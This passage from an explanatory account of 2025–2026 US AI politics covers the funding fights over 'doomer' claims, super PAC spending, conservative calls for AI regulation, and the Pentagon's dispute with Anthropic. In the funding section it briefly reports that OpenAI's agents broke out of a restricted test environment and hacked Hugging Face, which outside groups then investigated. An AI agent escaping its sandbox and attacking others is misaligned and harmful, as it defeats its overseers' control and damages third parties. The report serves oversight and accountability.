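OpenAI was looking for hidden donors too, but it suspected Elon Musk. Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional business, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

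One was Encode, which had sponsored SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. He kept quiet about the subpoenas until Newsom had signed the bill. The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, received a nearly identical demand.

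Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff was standard procedure, The Decoder reported. Encode had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying for it. Calvin said Musk was not. But Musk's lawsuit did not concern SB 53, so demanding a lobbyist's messages about the bill looks more like an attempt to learn what opponents were doing, or to make them stop. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it didn't "seem great".

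The demands resembled Jim Jordan's requests for the disinformation researchers' correspondence, except that they came from a company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed them among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about OpenAI and its enormous new foundation. They also fit poorly with Sacks's theory that effective altruists and Anthropic were behind the campaign for AI regulation, since OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the same campaigners.

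### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks named his theory the "Doomer Industrial Complex", echoing the "censorship-industrial complex" of 2023. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had turned Americans against AI. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm.

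The figures match a 2024 Ipsos survey, whose results for other countries weaken his argument. Canadians were about as doubtful as Americans, at 40%, and the Dutch were more doubtful, at 36%. If American donors had caused the distrust, American opinion should have stood out from that of other rich democracies, but it did not.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a better example of manufactured concern in April, when it described funded campaigns in which online influencers warned about AI. Viewers may well have mistaken the paid messages for spontaneous ones. Such messages can spread fear, but we can't infer from them how many people would have been afraid anyway.

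### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication scholar who has spent years mapping groups concerned with AI catastrophe. She lists hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and traces published grants to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the field is "top down" rather than grassroots, and that these donors have given it more than $1 billion.

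Weiss-Blatt explained the arithmetic in a post on X preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. She had two summaries of published grants, one totalling $500 million and the other $883 million. Neither included $665 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. Adding it gives roughly $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, depending on the summary. The grants cover about a decade, going back to the mid-2010s.

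Published figures for the largest funders allow a rough check:

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Justen's count) | More than $530 million | Since 2016 | AI risk |
| Open Philanthropy (a lower count) | About $336 million | 2017–2024 | AI safety, about 12% of all its giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $198 million | Period not given | AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Tallinn | $150 million | Since 2019 | All its grants |
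| FTX Future Fund | About $132 million | First half of 2022 | All its causes, including AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $665 million | 2021 | One gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin |

The lower count of Open Philanthropy's grants comes from an online tally quoted by Longterm Wiki, and the Longview and Tallinn figures come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article. Justen's figure plus those two comes to $878 million, very close to Weiss-Blatt's larger summary. Some of that money may be counted twice, since Longview advises other donors. But the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has also been giving money faster. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone to technical safety research, security and training people for the field. More than $1 billion is therefore a fair total for all the donors, even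 without Buterin's gift.

Buterin's $665 million shouldn't be added to the other figures, however. It was the paper value of a cryptocurrency with few buyers, and it measures what one institute received, while the other figures mostly measure what foundations gave away. If the institute passes some of it on to another group on Weiss-Blatt's map, anyone who adds up the figures carelessly will count the same dollars twice.

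"Propaganda" is also a poor description of much of the spending. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. A critic could point out that campaigners quote the papers this research produces, but anti-smoking campaigners quote medical research too, and that does not make it propaganda.

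In 2026 Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a far larger estimate. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, says that effective altruists and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, apparently for every cause it supports. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, much of it for global health and farm animals. If the 12% share in the online tally applied to the $3.9 billion, about $470 million would have gone to AI safety. The $37.8 billion is mainly a forecast of what Anthropic's founders will give if they sell their shares and keep their promises.

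Bull Moose is more persuasive about party politics. It counts $611 million in political donations from the donors it lists, 99.8% of it to Democrats, and says Moskovitz gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. Most of these gifts were not about AI, and some came from people with many other interests, such as Hoffman. Even so, a Republican has good reason to ask whether the AI policy such donors consider neutral is in fact neutral.

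### The other side's money

Sacks's allies had a large budget of their own. In August 2025, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

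Supporters of stricter rules responded with Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited force, because a group that receives money for one purpose can shift its other money to another.

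| 2026 elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate | More than $8.1 million |
| Public First's spending for Bores | About $15 million |
| Leading the Future's remaining funds after the election | Just over $20 million |

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Advocates of regulation outspent the accelerationists in that race by nearly two to one.

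Some of the industry's money was hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks also gave his blessing to a separate midterm operation, worth more than $100 million, to advance Trump's AI policy and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

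Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups at more than $180 million before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it covers more than the opponents of regulation, and it excludes lobbying. In 2024 Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic $720,000, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

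The donors Sacks complained about have therefore spent more over a decade, largely on research and training, while his own side raised more for the 2026 elections. The comparison is incomplete because there is no comparable public list of what AI companies spend on advertising, public relations and friendly research. The two sides also used similar language. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, complaining of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". In the essay that angered Sacks, Clark had said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was only a tool.

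### What funding can explain

Money helps determine which views people hear and who can make a career of holding them, but not whether the views are true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

A donor's influence makes some evidence less useful. Suppose a foundation hires mainly people who already fear AI, so its researchers would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. A reader who initially thought the danger had a 50% chance of being real should raise that estimate only to about 53% after hearing their warning. If the warning came instead from an independent researcher who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real but only 30% of the time if it were not, the reader should raise the estimate to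 75%. Selective hiring can therefore make a warning nearly useless as evidence of danger, but the warning still wouldn't be a reason to think AI is safe.

The discount also applies to Sacks, whose firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology. It applies much less to evidence that others can check without relying on a foundation's opinion. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

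### The problem of dependence

The same incident supports a better criticism of the funders. OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood and METR, to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist worked at the company for six days alongside two METR researchers. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that such scrutiny will come to depend on the price of AI companies' shares. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, but much of the next wave of donations will probably come from the founders and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the shares fall, there will be less money for checking the companies, and if they rise, the people who pay the investigators will have more to lose from a bad report.

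Something like this conflict already exists. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that Tallinn's money supports SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices but publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The article concedes that SaferAI has downgraded ratings, which suggests it was not simply doing favours, but argues that a medical researcher would have to disclose a similar connection. It also says the Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. A group that could lose nearly half its income by offending one donor has reason to be careful even if the donor gives it no instructions.

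Dependence on funders can also narrow the range of opinion. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a report on the Washington debate, quotes a researcher in AI and biosecurity who asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". The researcher thought policymakers had accepted existential risk through repetition and had skipped the work of asking, "Is there risk?" One anonymous complaint can't show how common this fear is, but people who have it are unlikely to complain under their own names. The early Horizon fellowship looked for candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interests. If enough programmes select people this way, their graduates will agree with one another, and outsiders may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

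Some people who fear AI also criticize effective altruism's ties to Anthropic, but for nearly the opposite reason. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Sacks thinks these ties produce too much regulation, while Williams thinks they produce too little.

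Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, accepted part of the criticism when Smith interviewed him. He said Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that the effective-altruist label carried "a lot of baggage". But he denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said many of its staff came from outside the movement. He defended the arrangement as a stopgap because governments move slowly and have struggled to keep technical staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good reason for donors to pay for the work now and for governments to take over some of it, since public inspectors' salaries would not depend on Moskovitz or on Anthropic's share price.

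### Concern outside the network

Many people who dislike AI have no connection with the donors and fear different things. Adelstein noted that people worry mostly about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. According to the Campaign Legal Center, a Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described the same anger in important races. This is strong evidence against the claim that donors manufactured the distrust, but it is not evidence that the public shares the donors' views. Safety advocates who cite such polls as support for work on catastrophic risk make a mistake similar to Sacks's.

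Super PACs also struggled to change voters' minds. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

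Evidence about what experts think is harder to separate from the network. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. Most respondents did not work for groups that the donors support, but AI Impacts itself has received money from Open Philanthropy. Only about 15% of the people it contacted answered, so the survey may overrepresent people who were already interested in the question.

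Sacks's explanation outlasted his White House job. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention in Washington with warnings about AI, and the hosts of "All-In", the podcast Sacks co-hosts, spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign, Basu reported. Working for an AI company gives people a financial reason to play down the danger, so anyone who judges warnings by who pays for them should give more weight to one from someone who has resigned.

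## 2025–2026: conservatives who want AI regulated

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters had turned against the AI companies months before David Sacks named the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed rich donors for Americans' fear of AI. In the spring of 2025, these supporters set out to stop a law that Sacks's allies badly wanted.

### The ban on state AI laws

That May, House Republicans passed Trump's main budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Some members had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, voted for the bill and later wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the ban as a violation of states' rights, according to Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

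Republican state officials objected because they had AI laws of their own. Texas state senator Angela Paxton had just helped pass protections for children, and the Texas legislature would not hold another regular session for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the bill and Trump's aim of "American AI dominance", but would not accept a clause that took away their power to protect their citizens.

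A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the 53 Republicans, with the vice president breaking a tie, could pass the ban without Democrats if they lost no more than three votes. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the Republicans who opposed it. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee by cutting the ban from ten years to five and adding exemptions. Steve Bannon and others then complained furiously to her staff. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that letting "tech bros" go ten years without rules would not work.

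Blackburn abandoned the deal. Early on July 1 she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Fewer senators opposed the ban than the vote implies, since even Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost. But Republicans controlled the Senate and had still failed to find 50 votes for a ban the technology industry wanted.

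Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill and an executive order. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* described opposition from both parties. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order put pressure on the states but did not cancel any law.

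### Children, work and God

These conservatives most often cited children as their reason for wanting AI regulated. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. Parents who had heard similar promises from social media companies did not want to wait for proof. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who took up the cause in 2026, said she was drawn in by the "monster of social media" and the lack of rules for it, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026).

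The religious objection is more fundamental. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described it to Woolf as a belief that God made people in his image and gave them a place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme "War Room", called trying to build a mind greater than the human one among the most "blasphemous endeavors" possible. Other believers asked for less, including a group of ministers who told the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but responsibly.

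Bannon objected to AI's leaders on both religious and class grounds. In Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), he says these leaders, among them Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are the most irresponsible people who could be in charge, because they want eternal life, money and power. Conservatives who thought technology companies had silenced them over COVID-19 and the 2020 election had another reason for distrust. Kremer said that the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now wanted freedom to develop dangerous AI. She thought the censors already had power because they owned the companies, whereas Sacks concluded from the same disputes that rules on AI would give censors new power.

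### The National Conservatism Conference

About 1,200 people, many of them from the administration, attended the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. Several speakers, including Senator Eric Schmitt, Jay Bhattacharya and Mike Benz, had taken part in the earlier fight over social media censorship. Benz spoke about AI and censorship, and Hawley warned about unemployment. Another speaker attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of human nature.

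Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, went furthest in a speech published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025). He argued that artificial superintelligence would be ruinous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put the chance that it would destroy humanity at well over 50%, compared with the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey. Because he knew many listeners would find extinction too remote, he spent most of the speech on what would happen if the AI companies succeeded.

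Miller's most developed argument was about work. He said that a machine able to learn any job would also learn the new jobs that economists usually expect to replace old ones, and faster than people could retrain. Families would then live on government payments funded by AI companies, with no guarantee that the companies would keep paying. He compared the machines to immigrants who would take jobs, multiply and never assimilate. On education, he repeated the complaint about woke AI, predicting that automated tutors would teach children the values of "Bay Area" leftists.

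Miller wanted a worldwide halt, enforced by treaty, and a campaign to shame developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". To the usual objection that China would go ahead anyway, he replied that the United States and China were like drivers racing toward a cliff. If both know that the winner goes over the edge, each does best to stop, whatever the other does. This argument holds only if both governments believe that winning would be disastrous. A government that thinks it can probably control superintelligence, and fears what its rival would do with it, still has a reason to race.

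Miller, a conservative who is active in effective altruism, hoped to recruit allies for people worried about AI, but one commenter, Kaj Sotala, objected that the speech demonised many of those people. Miller had listed rationalists, members of the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the worshippers of a new machine god. Miller replied that shame was the main weapon available, and that technical safety research often served to make AI companies look responsible. A Republican who heard the speech could therefore come away fearing extinction and despising AI safety researchers.

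### Where they agree with catastrophic-risk researchers

Like catastrophic-risk researchers, these conservatives fear losing control of AI, although few put it as strongly as Miller. The commentator Matt Walsh called AI "probably the greatest crisis we face as a species right now", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*. Both groups also want someone outside the AI companies to test powerful models before release.

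The religious argument can lead to the same policy from a different premise. Most catastrophic-risk researchers would welcome a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, but Allen would not, because he believes it is wrong for even an obedient machine to take humanity's place in creation. He told Transformer, for its article *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he had never been convinced AI would bring collective ruin, and he calls people who expect it "doomers".

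Worries about children and jobs are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety, though few of these conservatives would welcome the comparison. A law on chatbots for teenagers does nothing about bioweapons, but it does require government to have authority over AI companies, which explains why people with such different fears could unite against a ban on state laws.

### Humans First

In March 2026 Sacks accused Humans First, one group of these conservatives, of working for effective altruists. The group was holding public meetings for Trump supporters and progressives, and asking politicians to refuse money from big AI companies and their investors. While about 75 people were meeting in a Manhattan church, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" in an X post that drew more than 21 million views. Musk shared the post and called the matter "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives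 unite to push back on big AI*.

Sacks was promoting *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not win conservatives over to regulation under their own name, so they built a group with a populist look and recruited Allen as a co-founder. He also pointed to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a meeting of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans that January. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation. In Schachtel's view, the real aim of all this was to control what AI systems may say.

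He was right about who started Humans First. Transformer reports that Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California. The center lent the group money. Kremer, who joined early that year on Steinhauser's recommendation, said months later that the group had not repaid the loan but would not say how large it was.

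The center itself got part of its money from Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving. Transformer counts more than $10.5 million in grants between November 2022 and early 2024, and Schachtel counts more than $12 million. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. Nobody has published evidence that Moskovitz gave to Humans First directly or knew of the plan. Still, Humans First grew out of one nonprofit, with a loan of undisclosed size, so it hardly began as a spontaneous uprising.

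The claim that outsiders infiltrated the right is weaker. Allen was using "Humans First" to sum up his views in May 2025, before those talks, and Bannon was opposing the ban on state laws that June. Schachtel himself acknowledged that Bannon's and Beck's doubts might be genuine. He wrote that the organisers "harvested" these views without creating them, which is also true of most political coalitions.

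Schachtel's charge of censorship has the least support. He cited no proposal from Humans First to restrict what a chatbot may say. He inferred the aim from the way effective altruists supposedly define harmful content, but gave no example. He also had a side in the dispute, since Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action and places him among the accelerationist critics of Humans First.

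Members of Humans First answered angrily. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, confirmed the center's help and the loan. The center itself wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although it had taken a lot of the movement's money. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that she did not know who Moskovitz was, that he had not given to the center for several years, and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. "Several years" is a stretch if the grants ran into early 2024, and the unpaid loan weakens her claim of independence. But she had founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot, which makes it hard to believe that she was fronting for progressives.

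A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and its left wing began to form a separate organisation. Kremer said the two sides used different language and could not keep their supporters' trust while they shared a group. According to Transformer, the attacks also played a significant part in the split. Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan movement.

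In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. They used Trump's own language, complaining about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within days, Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had retreated from a planned order. When he signed a reduced version in June, Kremer called it a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

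The rebranding did not satisfy critics. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, which had turned to protests against data centres. At one protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Local opposition to data centres was never a priority of the Center for AI Safety, so the founders of Humans First seem to have kept little control over what it did.

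### Republican bills and the "hoax"

Republicans in Congress sponsored two kinds of AI bills. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. As introduced in July 2026, it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, giving business-friendly Republicans the single national standard they had wanted in 2025, but with federal rules attached. Cruz moved in the same direction when he joined the talks on a Senate AI safety bill.

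Hawley wanted something tougher. In September 2025 he had introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems and would bar developers from releasing one unless they took part in the evaluations. The two senators had first proposed licences two years earlier.

Trump made the disagreement more visible on September 14, 2026, when he called AI risks a "hoax" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. The next day, Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) said the speakers hoped to make Congress act faster.

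More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the ban on state laws, said, "It's not a hoax." Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana described "the Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Catastrophic-risk researchers fear something very similar. These lawmakers are a small part of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but Republicans there usually don't contradict Trump on the record.

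House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president by narrowing his hoax claim. Johnson said "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years," called the opposite idea the hoax, and suspected it was a scare timed for the election. But the Anthropic researcher whose warning had started the argument put the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10%, so he also thought people would probably survive.

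Other Republicans distrusted the AI companies so much that they did not believe the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some lawmakers dismissed talk of an apocalypse as a money grab by the largest AI firms. Bannon also distrusted those firms and wanted the government to control them.

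## 2026: the administration names effective altruism as an opponent

The administration first attacked effective altruism by name in February 2026, during a disagreement over a military contract. Trump called the risks of AI a hoax more than six months later.

### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than the public, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack enemy computers, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or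 shut the model down once it was installed, according to the fullest public account of the dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on surveillance of Americans and on the use of Claude in weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, Dario Amodei argued that AI could assemble information about Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons whose mistakes kill people. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

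The department thought that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael also had a practical objection. He said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander with no plan to cross the limits could still reasonably refuse this arrangement, because it might require calling a supplier in the middle of an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

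### The measures of February 27

Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to spy or sabotage. The two threats conflicted, since they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26.

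At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The phrase dates from this contract dispute, although Forlini and others quoted it again during the September campaign. Hegseth also wrote of Anthropic's "defective altruism" and barred everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, this would prevent a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

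Treasury, State, NASA and other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days. On March 3 Hegseth formalized the supply chain label. The department justified the label with a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

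### How a contract dispute became "woke"

Neither limit had anything to do with race, sex or what a chatbot may say, but Hegseth had connected such subjects with limits on use in January, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts. He gave the order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", where he also rejected models with ideological "tuning". In a speech a few days later he promised that the department's AI would not be "woke". A model that lectures its user and a contract that rules out certain weapons are similar in that both can look like a developer imposing its values on a customer, but openly declining a job does not slant the company's product.

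The administration could easily link Anthropic to effective altruism, because some of the company's founders and early investors had ties to the movement and David Sacks had spent months accusing the company of spreading fear. But the reasons the judge quotes from Michael's memorandum concern contract terms, control and trust. The ideological explanation appeared in the public posts, where it made a technical dispute easy for Trump's supporters to follow. In a message to employees that leaked on March 4, Amodei gave a political explanation, writing that the department disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. The judge's findings best support the last reason, since Hegseth had tied his threat directly to the limits.

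Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and the libertarian Cato Institute. Dean Ball, who had called SB 1047's supporters a threat to technology, joined another brief supporting the company.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and challenges to them go to different courts.

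| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Lin struck down the label under the 2010 law and ruled against the wider ban |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit, Washington | The panel upheld the label under the 2018 law, 2–1 |
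| October 13 | D.C. Circuit, Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model after the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized them. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's continued interest in Anthropic's products influenced her decision. In April, White House officials had discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model. "None of that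 is consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur," she wrote, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The judges in Washington gave officials more leeway. In April they weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

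Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military cannot plan around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026), but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

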